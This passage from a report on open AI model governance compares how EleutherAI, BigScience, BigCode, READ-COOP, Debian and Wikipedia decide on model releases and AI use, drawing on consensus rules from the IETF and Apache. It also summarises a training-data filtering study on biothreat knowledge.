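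Her point about hidden information fits this group less well. Phang and colleagues report that almost all research discussion happened in public, searchable text channels, and that some newcomers were leading projects within weeks. Anyone could watch GPT-NeoX-20B being trained, and the first outsider to notice seems to have been an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. The group kept a few private channels for administration and moderation, so an outsider could follow the technical work closely without learning who had the final say on a release.

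Freeman accepted that informal groups could be effective if they were small, communicated constantly, concentrated on a specific task and did not depend on specialists. EleutherAI had a clear task and plenty of communication, but training large models requires rare skills. After GPT-NeoX-20B, several leaders left for other jobs and those who remained sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was finished. When a group depends on a few specialists, they have influence over a release whether or not they want it, because others cannot easily check their work or replace them.

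### What incorporation changed

By mid-2022 Biderman had similarly concluded that the group was "too chaotic and unstructured", according to EleutherAI, and that people with highly paid skills would not keep working for free. She planned its conversion into a nonprofit research institute, and EleutherAI announced the change in early 2023. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* names Biderman as executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner as head of alignment and Shivanshu Purohit as head of engineering. The funders included CoreWeave and two AI companies, Stability AI and Hugging Face.

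The new institute also had a board of directors, which was to include Leahy and Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher at the University of North Carolina. The NonProfit Times reported instead that Leahy would join a "board of advisers". Advisers, unlike directors, have no power to decide. EleutherAI's announcement is the better evidence, but it described the board's role only as giving "guidance".

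Today EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. According to its website, the Discord server "does not strongly differentiate" between these groups. This probably helps volunteers contribute as equals, but it makes formal authority harder to see. The institute can dismiss an employee who publishes a model without permission, but if a volunteer does so, it can do little more than remove them from the server and revoke their access.

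EleutherAI's *Staff* lists Biderman alone under "Leadership", followed by research teams and a head of policy and ethics, Aviya Skowron. The policy team's stated responsibilities are data governance, licensing and engagement with AI policy, and do not include approving models. *Staff* does not cover the board.

Other public information is also limited. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by an outside company, lists the institute as a public charity in Washington, DC, that has been tax-exempt since November 2023. It gives revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000, but has no data from the institute's tax filings and no directors' names. On Form 990, the full annual return for American charities, an organisation must state whether members elect any of its board, so a completed form would show whether EleutherAI's contributors have that right. The form has no question about who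 approves a model.

Bylaws would normally specify how directors are chosen and removed, but they often leave everyday decisions to the executive director. EleutherAI's public descriptions of itself do not specify whether Biderman can publish a model's weights without the board's approval, whether a project team can do so without hers, or whether Leahy's limit on unprecedented models still applies.

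Without a clear rule, much depends on who is in charge. At Conjecture, Leahy adopted a policy of not publishing models by default. After EleutherAI incorporated, Biderman made the opposite case to American senators. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she argued that keeping models closed only hides their dangers and that companies' safety filters are easy to get around. She also thought that developers should give users enough information to judge which uses are acceptable, because developers cannot know this in advance.

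Deciding whether to release models had become easier for EleutherAI by then. At the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth among the largest freely available language models, and the group no longer felt that researchers depended on EleutherAI for access. It turned to studying how models learn, and its next major release, Pythia, was a set of smaller models with between 19 million and 13 billion parameters. Publishing them added little danger, so this work did not test how the institute would handle a model its leaders considered risky.

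### Making the safety decision before training

EleutherAI now has a research programme on what it calls open-weight safety, by which it means safeguards that remain useful when anyone can download and fine-tune a model. The best-known result is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study with the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers tested whether they could keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing relevant documents from its training data.

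They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might be dangerous, then checked those documents with a trained classifier. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of biological threats but performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

The researchers tested whether the protection would last by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards that developers add after training.

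Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. The experiment covered only one kind of danger and fairly small models, and an attacker with more data might succeed where the researchers did not.

For a volunteer group, filtering the training data reduces the damage one person can do by publishing a model without permission. The people who choose the data then make the important decision, and they must make it before anyone can test the finished model.

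A group that filters its training data still has to decide what to release. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its unfiltered models as well as the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them. That was reasonable for models of this size, but a group that trained both versions of a much more capable model would have to decide who could have the unfiltered one.

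## Consensus among working groups: BigScience and BigCode

EleutherAI published its early models without an agreed way to settle disputes about them. BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM in 2021–2022, and its successor BigCode each had hundreds of participants and tried to decide by consensus. A proposal passes without a vote once the group has answered the objections or the objectors have withdrawn them. In both projects, a small group of organisers could make the decision if discussion failed, and several organisers worked for the companies that had started the project.

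### From proposal to result

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has used consensus for decades. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes how it should work. When someone makes a proposal, the chair of the working group asks whether anyone cannot live with it, and why. This separates people who see a real problem from those who would merely have preferred something else. The group then discusses each objection and either changes the proposal or explains why it will not. Once the group has dealt with every objection, the chair declares the result, which anyone can appeal.

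The chair considers unanswered objections, not the number of supporters. If 100 people call a protocol ready and five point out that it would congest the network, there is no consensus until the group has addressed that objection. A chair can declare consensus over the objections of 100 people if the group has already answered their point and they have nothing to add. Resnick imagines a participant who loses an argument and gets colleagues, some of them from sales and marketing, to flood the mailing list with support.

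Agreement can also be false. People who still think a proposal is badly flawed may run out of energy and give up, which Resnick calls capitulation. Or two people may each drop a valid objection so that both of their proposals pass, which he calls horse-trading. If either happened in a release decision, the group would appear to agree without having dealt with a known danger. Resnick's remedy is to keep a serious objection open until the group answers it, even if nobody is still pressing it.

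### What one objector can do

The IETF requires only "rough consensus", because one stubborn person could stop anything if everyone had to be satisfied. The chair can go ahead despite a continuing objection, provided that the group has properly considered it and given the objector reasons. One person can therefore force the group to answer an objection but cannot block a proposal forever. Requiring unanimity leads a group to block many safe models, and rough consensus avoids much of this problem. But it makes the chair powerful, because the chair judges whether the group's answer was good enough.

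The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports hundreds of open-source software projects, lets a single objector block a code change but not a release. For routine matters, its projects use "lazy consensus", under which a contributor announces a plan and goes ahead if nobody objects, usually within 72 hours. Anyone with a binding vote can veto a code change. The veto needs a technical justification to be valid, and a valid veto stands until the objector withdraws it. A release needs at least three votes in favour from the project's management committee, and more votes for than against.

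This arrangement suits software because a project can usually fix a released bug in the next version. Nobody can recall published model weights, so a veto just before publication would be more useful than one over changes to the code.

Suppose 20 people want to publish a model's weights and one objects that nobody has tested whether the model helps with cyberattacks. Under the IETF's approach, the chair would have to wait until the group had run the test or given a good reason to skip it. Under Apache's release rule, the group would publish the model, by 20 votes to one.

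The two organisations also treat silence differently. Under lazy consensus, silence means assent, much as it did when EleutherAI's team began training GPT-NeoX-20B after hearing no dissent. Resnick thinks it absurd to declare consensus for a proposal that nobody opposes but nobody actively supports, and his standard is safer for a model release.

### How BigScience divided the work

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and the French public bodies GENCI, which had built the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS, which operated it. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three soon settled on training a very large language model, so that researchers outside a few private companies could study one. The project then applied for a grant of computing time.

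*BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes public release as the goal of the collaboration. People who joined later could influence how BigScience released its model, but arguing to keep it private would therefore have meant opposing the project's purpose.

Over 1,200 people eventually registered. In a working document, BigScience set out three main roles:

- advisers, which everyone became on joining, read a newsletter every two weeks and gave feedback;
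- participants joined a working group and did part of its work;
- chairs coordinated a working group, organised its decisions and, if nobody else was active, did the minimum themselves.

The project started with ten proposed working groups and ended with 30, on subjects including training data, model design, evaluation, law and carbon emissions. Anyone could propose a new group or offer to chair one. Existing chairs had a say in who joined them, and the organisation group voted if there was a choice to make. The working document lists 16 members of that group. The document also warns volunteers to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness", and says that chairs who were not doing enough could be asked to step down, by Wolf in particular.

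BigScience decided most questions by consensus, but a few organisers voted to choose the chairs who ran the discussions. This choice mattered because the chairs had a lot of discretion. Akiki and colleagues report that, before making a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, add that BigScience wanted consensus "rather than unanimity", and that discussion continued until participants had dealt with all major objections. Neither paper identifies who judged which objections were major and who was affected, so this probably fell to the chairs.

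### The ethical charter and the right to object

BigScience's main statement of principle was an ethical charter. Participants began with a shared document, met every two weeks for months, and discussed the charter in writing between meetings. Akiki and colleagues found that more people took part once there was a first draft to argue about. Experts in applied ethics and law made the final revision.

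The organisers then used a questionnaire to get the charter adopted. This allowed less discussion of individual points, but it reached people who had no time for ethical debates. It was closer to a vote than to consensus, because people can disagree on a form without anyone having to answer them. Akiki and colleagues do not report how many people responded or how many disagreed.

The charter gives any member who does not feel aligned with one of its values a right to object "at appropriate times and places". BigScience did not specify in the charter where those places were, who had to respond, or what would happen if the objector was not satisfied. The right concerns the charter's values, so it does not clearly cover an objection to releasing BLOOM. A member of an IETF working group is in a stronger position, because the chair cannot declare a result until the group has considered the objection,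 and the member can appeal.

The charter would not have settled a dispute about release either. Its drafters chose the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values coexist even when they conflict, over ethical theories that look for a single definition of each value. Openness and responsibility are both core values, and neither outranks the other. The charter promises to release the model "on an open basis" while taking its risks into account, which could have supported either publishing the weights immediately or restricting them.

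BigScience kept the charter vague so that hundreds of people from different countries and professions could accept it, and so that individual working groups could adapt its values to their own problems. The charter gave people shared terms for debating a release, but they had to make the decision by other means.

### Choosing the release terms

Early on, BigScience had not decided how open the model would be. Its working document outlined the options of giving everyone access or requiring researchers to log in through a portal, and left the choice to the organising committee responsible for the model. One working group was responsible for preparing policies and an ethical framework for sharing the model. Its four chairs were Wolf, Valentin Danchev, Danish Contractor and Aaron Gokaslan. Gokaslan had helped publish the copy of GPT-2 at Brown University in 2019.

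About 30 people joined this group, including all four chairs of the legal and ethical group that coordinated work on the charter. The overlap helped carry the charter's principles into the release policy, but it also meant that the two groups did not provide independent checks.

In July 2022 BigScience published BLOOM's weights under a responsible AI licence (RAIL), which lets people use and share the model but forbids the uses it lists. In an overview of the project, Jernite, Ilić and colleagues (2022) present this as a balance between helping many kinds of people to use the model and acknowledging its potential harms. BigScience also provided evaluations of the model and a "model card" describing appropriate and inappropriate uses.

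Akiki and colleagues credit the legal and ethical group with the licence but do not explain how participants agreed on its terms, why open weights were chosen over a portal for researchers, or who gave final approval. The available record therefore shows who prepared the release but not who could have stopped it.

Most of BigScience's organised activity ended with its closing workshop on 27 May 2022, before the release, although some working groups continued. Its charter had promised that working groups would help oversee the use of its models. A community formed for one project can agree on conditions for a release, but it may no longer be there to respond if problems arise later.

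### How disputes ended

The clearest disagreement was among members of several working groups over which kinds of personal information to remove from the training data. BigScience planned to use automatic pattern-matching rules to remove details such as email addresses from text collected in a general web crawl. Stricter rules would protect more people, but the tools were imprecise and could also delete ordinary numbers and dates, which the model needed to see to learn how people use them.

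Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) write that the dispute "tested the consensus-based decision process" before the participants settled on final rules. They do not identify who, if anyone, had to give way. Participants did raise the safety concern while they could still act on it. Nobody has a reliable way to remove specific personal details from a model after training, so the same objection just before release would have come too late.

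When several working groups disagreed, for example about the project's timetable, their chairs and any other available members discussed the issue by video and in writing. They usually reached consensus, but Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis report that "in a few cases" the participants asked another core organiser to decide. Everyone involved would have known that an organiser could end the argument, so a person who expected the organiser to agree with them had less reason to compromise.

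The computing grant also limited how long people could argue. BigScience could use the supercomputer only during a fixed period, so the training data had to be ready in time. Ideally, participants would have agreed on rules for governing the data, then found sources, and then prepared and analysed the text. But finishing the rules first would have risked hundreds of participants losing access to the supercomputer, so they did as much of this work as they could at the same time, with what Akiki and colleagues call "more or less success".

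Akiki and colleagues write that BigScience, as a bottom-up, consensus-based project, had difficulty making decisions by fixed dates, and that Hugging Face often solved the problem by committing resources. Two of the company's employees managed the programme, one full time and one part time. The article describes no case in which they overruled an objector. But an employee with a deadline will make choices that the group has not yet discussed, and later participants will then have to argue for changing existing work.

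Several of the people who wrote this account worked for Hugging Face, so they had some reason to emphasise its contribution. But they also had reason to play it down, because the project's reputation depended on its being a community effort, and they still doubted that the project would have achieved as much without the company's help.

Hugging Face also controlled much of the infrastructure. Most discussions took place in its Slack workspace, where participants were guests, and the company hosted the finished model on its website. France restricted access to the supercomputer, so even people in the engineering group did not automatically get an account. Most participants could therefore object to a training run or a release, but could not carry one out or block it themselves.

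BigScience was not a legal entity. Its organisers considered setting one up, which could have raised money and hired staff, but decided that it would take too long. Staying informal made it easier for people in industry to take part without their managers' formal approval. It also meant that BigScience could not pay contributors and relied on other organisations for everything it could not get from volunteers.

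### BigCode's steering committee

BigCode, which builds models that write computer code, was inspired by BigScience but made its leadership more explicit. Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow proposed the project to Wolf. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), their companies first signed a research agreement covering the training and release of models, then invited other researchers to join.

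| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Organisers from Hugging Face and elsewhere | A steering committee led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow |
| Participants | Over 1,200 registered | 675 in May 2023 |
| Computing power | A French public supercomputer | The two companies' own machines |
| When discussion failed | In a few cases, participants asked a core organiser to decide | The steering committee could break a tie |
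| Main model | BLOOM, July 2022 | StarCoder, May 2023 |

Participants needed a professional research background and enough time to contribute. They could join any working group or task force and take part in its decisions, but needed the steering committee's approval to start and lead a new one. If a group could not resolve a disagreement, its lead held a further discussion. The steering committee broke the tie only "as a last resort". It also managed the overall project, including its research strategy and publication goals.

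De Vries led the committee with Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face. Together with the original core team that supported them, they numbered four people from each company and nobody from outside. Hughes and colleagues do not explain how the committee would settle a disagreement between the two companies. The project needed both companies' computers and staff, so in practice either could probably have stopped a model before training.

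BigCode let software developers outside the project check whether their code was in The Stack, its training dataset, and have it removed from future versions without having to persuade anyone. By the time the team prepared StarCoder's training data, 44 people had asked for removal. Removal was automatic once BigCode had verified who they were, which made this right more definite than the right to object in BigScience's charter. But it covered only the developers' own code, and copies in other people's repositories could remain in the dataset. Some of those who opted out would have preferred BigCode to ask permission first, but they had no comparable way to change that policy.

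In May 2023 BigCode released StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model, under a licence similar to BLOOM's. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such models could suggest insecure code or help people write malicious software. They describe the licence's restrictions and a tool for finding the source of code that the model reproduces, but they do not describe a separate safety review or say who approved the release. The steering committee was responsible for publication goals, which suggests that it made the final decision.

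BigCode's arrangement was less egalitarian than BigScience's but easier to understand. A participant who lost an argument could find out who had the power to decide it and which companies employed those people. Jo Freeman's complaint that nobody can challenge the leaders of an informal group, because officially it has none, therefore applies less to BigCode. Participants still had no formal right to choose or remove the committee.

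### What participants gained and lost

Consensus suited these projects partly because a fair vote would have been difficult to organise. More than 1,200 people registered with BigScience, but the organisers could trace contributions to its published work from only 365 of them. If everyone registered could vote, people who had done nothing could have outvoted those who built the model, while limiting the vote to contributors would have excluded critics who joined to give advice. The IETF has the same difficulty because it has no formal members. Under consensus, an adviser with a good objection could in principle hold up a decision without anyone having to decide who counted as a member.

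The working groups also brought in people who would not normally influence a model. BigScience's lawyers, linguists and social scientists worked alongside its engineers from early in the project, and native speakers helped choose the sources and filters for their languages. Their advice could change the training data, whereas a panel reviewing only the finished model could have accepted it, rejected it or attached conditions, but nothing more.

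Evidence about how participants felt is limited. Akiki and colleagues surveyed them at the end of BigScience, but only 24 replied, or about 2% of those who had registered. Respondents liked the project's openness and rated collaboration highly. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out. People who had lost interest or left in frustration were probably less likely to answer.

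Even this friendly group rated communication between working groups much lower than communication within them, which is a serious weakness when a safety problem found by one group has to reach another. People who joined late struggled to navigate the many channels. When asked what the project should do differently, most wanted "a bit more steering", along with more funding and the chance to join earlier. In other words, some participants would have accepted less consensus in return for clearer direction.

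Consensus also favours people with more time to take part. BigScience tried to reduce this advantage by relying on written discussion, but its organisers found they still needed live meetings for subtle points, and no meeting time suited every continent. Disputes between groups involved the chairs and whoever else was available. Someone with a full-time job elsewhere could easily miss the conversation where others answered their objection.

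Paid staff had the greatest advantage. Hughes and colleagues estimate that company employees gave BigCode the equivalent of six full-time workers, and that the hundreds of volunteers together gave at least as much. If the volunteers' total was close to that minimum, the average volunteer gave far less time than the average staff member. The employees could follow discussions across the project's 48 Slack channels, while most volunteers could realistically follow only a few. Staff would therefore usually have known more about ordinary decisions, although no rule gave them greater influence over those decisions.

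A group could reduce these problems without giving up consensus. It could publish each release proposal with a fixed period for objections, keep a public list of objections and answers, and name in advance the person who judges whether an answer is adequate. That person should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. Volunteers would still be less informed than staff, but it would be harder to ignore an unanswered objection to meet a deadline.

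### Later projects

BigCode is the clearest successor to BigScience, and it continued after StarCoder. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the paper on its next generation of models, still refers readers to the 2023 governance card. It is unclear whether any project in 2025 or 2026 has repeated the whole arrangement of open participation, decisions by consensus and a large final model. Public money still supports open models such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Like BLOOM, Apertus is publicly funded and supports many languages, but the Swiss institutions led the work themselves rather than handing it to an open community of volunteers.

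## Votes by members: cooperatives and volunteer associations

BigScience and BigCode relied on consensus partly because they could not easily say who should have a vote. Cooperatives and membership associations keep a register of members, so they can count votes. But members usually elect the people who run the organisation and leave decisions about individual products to them. READ-COOP, a European cooperative that runs a text-recognition service, and Debian, a volunteer association that distributes free software, can both make a model available without a member vote.

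### What members decide

Members of a cooperative normally vote on its bylaws, elect its board, approve its annual accounts and decide whether to dissolve it. READ-COOP is a European Cooperative Society, a legal form for cooperatives with members in more than one EU country. Under *Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003* (2003), every member of such a society may speak and vote on agenda items at general meetings.

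READ-COOP's *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE* (2022) divide the main decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the statutes, merging or dissolving | General meeting of members | Three quarters of votes cast |
| Electing and removing directors, approving accounts, setting membership fees | General meeting | More than half, with a run-off in elections if necessary |
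| Principles of business policy and strategy | General meeting | More than half |
| Contracts of special strategic importance or worth over €50,000 | Board | More than half |
| Current business | Managing directors, if the board appoints them | No vote |

The statutes contain no clause on releasing models. The board must approve strategic contracts, but publishing a model is not in itself a contract, so the managing directors could probably treat a release as current business unless the board had reserved the decision for itself.

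READ-COOP's members could take more control without rewriting the statutes. The board must follow the principles of business policy that the general meeting adopts, and members with 10% of the votes can put a motion on the agenda. They could propose, for example, that the cooperative publish the weights of its main models only with a general meeting's approval. A simple majority would probably be enough to pass the motion.

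Members would find it much harder to stop a release at short notice. A general meeting needs 30 days' notice, or 15 in urgent cases, so the model could be released before members voted. The board can also refuse to answer a member's question if the answer is likely to damage the cooperative. If tests showed how to misuse a model, the board might have good reason to keep the results secret, and members would have to vote without the most important evidence.

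### Why it matters whether members agree

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered an explanation for this division of labour in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Owners have to monitor managers, bear financial risk and make decisions together. Making decisions together is easy when they want much the same thing. When their interests differ, they spend longer arguing, and a well-organised minority may push through decisions that harm the rest. Hansmann noticed that farmers' cooperatives often handle a single crop, and that workers in employee-owned firms often do similar jobs.

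Disagreement can also make the result of a vote arbitrary. Suppose a cooperative has three equally large groups of members, who rank the options for a new model as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Publish the weights | Host the model | Withhold it |
| Archives | Host the model | Withhold it | Publish the weights |
| Freelance transcribers | Withhold it | Publish the weights | Host the model |

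The freelancers fear losing work to the model, but if it is released, they would rather run it themselves than pay the cooperative for access. Two thirds of members prefer publishing to hosting, two thirds prefer hosting to withholding, and two thirds prefer withholding to publishing. If the chair first puts publishing against hosting, and then the winner against withholding, the cooperative withholds the model. If the first vote is between hosting and withholding, the cooperative publishes it. If the first vote is between withholding and publishing, the cooperative hosts it. The chair can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

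Cooperatives can limit these problems by giving members few decisions and leaving the rest to an elected board. The debate then takes place in a smaller group that meets more often and knows more. Members still need to agree broadly on what they want from the board, or the same conflict will recur in board elections.

Voting is easier when members have similar interests, but that doesn't make a release safer for other people. For example, a cooperative's members might all profit from a model that helps fraudsters, while the victims of the fraud have no vote on its release.

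### READ-COOP's members and their votes

READ-COOP's members are unusually similar in that most want to turn images of old documents into text, which the cooperative's service, Transkribus, does with AI. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) traces Transkribus to two research projects that received €10.6 million from the European Commission between 2013 and 2019. When the money ran out, the universities involved and their partners founded the cooperative in July 2019 to keep the service going.

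An individual member buys one share for €250 and has one vote. Institutions have to buy at least four shares and get one vote for every four, up to five votes. A university that invests €5,000 therefore has five times the voting power of a historian who invests €250. "Investing members", who support the cooperative but do not use its services, can together hold no more than a quarter of all votes.

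In October 2024 READ-COOP had 227 members in 30 countries. Individuals made up 45% of them but owned only 10% of the shares, while universities, libraries and archives owned 56%. Transkribus had 235,000 user accounts at the time, or about 1,000 for every member. Some of those users worked for member institutions, but most had no vote, even indirectly, and could not attend members' meetings.

The share of members taking part in the annual meeting has fallen as membership has grown. In 2020, 34 of 55 members (62%) took part in person or by proxy. In 2025, 75 of 255 (29%) did, and they held 41% of the registered votes, so a simple majority at that meeting represented only about a fifth of all votes. Turnout is still high for a cooperative. Terras and colleagues cite earlier research in which at least 95% of cooperative members took no part in governance.

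Members elect a board of two to five directors for terms of up to three years, and can remove them. In October 2024 two of the five directors were employees, and the chair, Günter Mühlberger, had led the second research project. READ-COOP had 36 staff, many of them part-time, whose managers reported to the board. Staff and directors met every week, while most members saw the accounts once a year. The staff and directors would nearly always know more about a particular model than the members would.

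When it registered as a company in 2019, READ-COOP announced that "the final say" lay with the general meeting. The meeting does choose the directors and set the cooperative's overall direction, but on day-to-day changes the cooperative has consulted members instead. Andy Stauder, its managing director until May 2025, called this "direct democracy", giving as examples a new pricing system and the move from a desktop program to a website. The managers collected members' feedback on both and took it into account, which may have given members a great deal of influence, but the managers still made the decisions.

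Most of this information comes from people with an interest in the cooperative's success. The article on READ-COOP was written almost entirely by members, several of whom have sat on its board. Only one of the article's two peer reviewers approved it. The attendance figures are more reliable than the general praise, because READ-COOP had to keep minutes of the meetings and the article reports the decline as well as the high average.

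### Who makes a user's model public

Transkribus users can train their own models to read, for example, the handwriting of one seventeenth-century clerk. Many of these models become available to other users. Neither the statutes nor Terras and colleagues specify who must approve a model's release. The person who trained the model can presumably choose to share it, but READ-COOP runs the service and could probably refuse to list it, or remove it later.

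Sharing a model on Transkribus seems closer to offering hosted access than to publishing its weights. READ-COOP keeps its recognition software and servers private, so other users run the shared model through its service. An unreliable model could waste people's time and fill a digital archive with errors, but the cooperative could stop offering it.

The decision to keep the core technology closed has mattered more. Critics have complained that Transkribus, which began with public money, is not fully open. Terras and colleagues reply that publishing its underlying model could lead to misuse and threaten the income that pays for the service. They also want to protect archives from large AI companies that copy archive collections without permission. These arguments have some merit, but members benefit from the income, and outsiders who want a free copy of the model have no vote.

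Members have some power over a model before it is trained. READ-COOP's newer models depend on members agreeing to share their corrected transcriptions. *Dutch Demeter I*, a model for Dutch handwriting released in February 2024, was trained on 18 million words supplied by members, including the city archive of Amsterdam and the Dutch national archive. An archive that objected to such a model could withhold its documents without winning a vote. It could not stop other members from contributing theirs, but the model would be worse if enough members refused.

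### Debian's vote that did not happen

Debian's volunteers assemble a free operating system mostly from other projects' software, so they have to decide whether to distribute models that others have built. The volunteers who manage Debian's archive normally check whether new software meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, the project's definition of free software. Debian's developers, who are its voting members, can also settle a question by passing a general resolution.

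In April 2025 a developer named Mo Zhou proposed a general resolution on AI models. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have declared that a model does not meet Debian's guidelines if its developer publishes it under a free licence but withholds the original training data or training program. Debian could not then have included the model in "main", the official part of its archive. Zhou left open whether it could go into "non-free", a separate section for software that doesn't meet the guidelines.

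Free software is supposed to let people study and change a program. Anyone with a model's weights can run and fine-tune it, but without the training data they can't check what it learned from or retrain it. On this view, the weights alone are more like a finished program than its source code. The proposal concerned users' freedom, not safety, and a model excluded from Debian would have remained available elsewhere.

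A Debian general resolution needs five sponsors before formal discussion can begin. Zhou (2025) asked for sponsors on a Debian mailing list in *Need your help on the AI-DFSG general resolution*, and said this was his first attempt at proposing one. Eight people sponsored it, and the discussion period began on 21 April.

Developers soon raised practical problems. One asked on the mailing list how many models already in main would break the new rule, since Debian usually wants an estimate before a policy change makes existing packages unacceptable. Another said the cost of storing raw training data was a main argument against the proposal, but still thanked Zhou and noted that Debian had helped bring about a change in the licence of Qt, a widely used software library, in 2000. Perhaps some model developers would publish their training data if enough projects insisted on having it.

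Others began to draft alternatives. Thorsten Glaser circulated a *Counter-Proposal* (2025) without realising that the matter was heading for a vote. A reader's comment on LWN, a Linux news site, suggested that Glaser's text was more hostile to AI in tone but more permissive in one respect. It would have allowed some models into "contrib", a section for free software that depends on non-free material, if Debian could at least redistribute their training data.

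These alternatives needed time, but Debian tries to keep such discussions short. Zhou wrote on 5 May that his proposal was mature but the others were premature, and that he did not want to rush his opponents into finishing theirs. By 8 May he had withdrawn his proposal. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, then withdrew an alternative that lacked enough sponsors, to make it harder "to accidentally have a vote we are not ready for".

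Zhou had enough support to call a vote but withdrew the proposal so that others could prepare. Debian's constitution would have allowed another developer to take it over within 24 hours, but it never reached a vote, and the question went back to the people who manage the archive. Zhou's decision was generous, but it left the rules on models unclear.

### What Debian voted on instead

In August 2026, Debian's members voted on a different AI question, whether contributors could use large language models in their work for the project (*General Resolution*, 2026). They ranked eight proposals, from a complete ban to broad acceptance of AI tools, along with "none of the above".

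Debian compares each pair of options to see which one more voters ranked higher, and an option that beats every other wins. The order of voting therefore doesn't matter. Debian has a further rule for cases where the preferences form a circle, as in the example of the researchers, archives and freelancers, but the 2026 vote didn't need it. "Responsible Use of Generative AI" beat every other option, and its narrowest win was by 203 votes to 148.

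Under the winning text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, and contributors are responsible for whatever they submit. The strictest proposal would have amended Debian's Social Contract, one of its founding documents, and therefore needed three times as many votes as "none of the above". It got 144 votes, while "none of the above" got 257.

At least 409 of the 1,045 developers (39%) took part. The result shows that a large group with sharply different opinions can choose a general policy by voting. Discussion and voting took five weeks, which would be a long time to spend on each new version of a model. The vote did not settle Zhou's question of whether a model without its training data is free software, because it was about contributors' use of AI.

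### How Wikipedia's editors stopped a trial

Wikipedia's volunteers have less formal power than Debian's. They write and check the articles, but the Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit with paid staff, runs the servers and develops much of the software. The foundation has no voting members. Editors help choose some of its trustees but have no formal veto over new features.

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation told editors of the English Wikipedia that it planned a two-week trial of AI-generated article summaries on the mobile site. The summaries would have appeared above the volunteers' text, labelled as unverified. Editors responded angrily on a public discussion page. They feared that mistakes would damage Wikipedia's reputation for accuracy, and pointed out that articles already began with a summary that people had written and checked. The foundation paused the trial within days, the news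 site 404 Media reported that month.

The editors succeeded because the foundation depends on their unpaid work. Staff could have switched the summaries on, but they could not have made volunteers correct them or keep editing. Some editors also have the technical access to interfere with features they dislike. In 2014 an administrator on the German Wikipedia changed the site's code to disable a new image viewer. The foundation then locked the code against local administrators, but gave up that power in 2015 after a long dispute. Its staff therefore had reason to take the 2025 objections seriously.

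Afterwards, the foundation did not give editors a right to approve such features. Its representative accepted that staff should have discussed the idea with editors sooner, and said the foundation had no plans to introduce summaries without their involvement. This commitment covered only one feature and did not specify how many editors had to agree or who would count them. Editors and the foundation could later disagree about whether a few weeks of discussion counted as involvement.

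This kind of informal veto works best for a hosted service, which staff can still switch off after volunteers object.

### Cooperative AI in 2025 and 2026

Few cooperatives build AI models. After searching for a year, Terras and colleagues found no cooperative besides READ-COOP that openly develops and hosts an AI platform for other people to use. Andi Argast (2026), in *The Other AI*, heard much the same from a READ-COOP member at a conference on cooperative AI in Istanbul in late 2025. That member was probably Terras, so this adds little independent evidence, but Argast had gone there to look for examples and also left wanting more of them.

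Argast belongs to Hypha, a worker-owned Canadian technology cooperative. Hypha has built a small project called RooLLM, partly because of privacy concerns about commercial chatbots. It has also made a prototype that helps founders of cooperatives draft bylaws. Both are attempts to apply AI to a cooperative's own work, and neither involves training a large model.

Hypha is also studying whether it and CanTrust, another Canadian cooperative, could offer AI tools to others. Kenzie Love, writing for the Canadian Worker Co-operative Federation, reports that the two are working together on the feasibility study, which received money from a development programme run by Co-operators. The planned system would run a model locally so that an organisation kept control of its data. It could, for example, search 15 years of client files to answer a question. Love says the work was at an early stage.

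| Project | Stage | Does it train its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| READ-COOP's Transkribus | Operating since 2015, as a cooperative since 2019 | Yes, for reading historical documents |
| Hypha's RooLLM and bylaw tool | Small internal project and prototype | No sign of this |
| Hypha and CanTrust's AI tools | Feasibility study | The plan is to run a model locally |
| Cooperative data centres for AI | Argast's proposal | Not applicable |

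No member-owned organisation is known to train large general-purpose models, so there is no direct evidence of how a cooperative would handle releasing a model that could do serious harm. READ-COOP's record comes from a narrow tool whose mistakes are usually misread words, and its members have had little reason to argue about public safety.

### Who would pay for a larger model

The main obstacle is money, because READ-COOP's members have invested little compared with what the public spent on developing Transkribus. Individuals own about a tenth of the shares, so if each held one share in October 2024, the whole membership had invested around €255,000. That is less than 3% of the €10.6 million the two research projects received. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because individuals can buy extra shares without getting extra votes.

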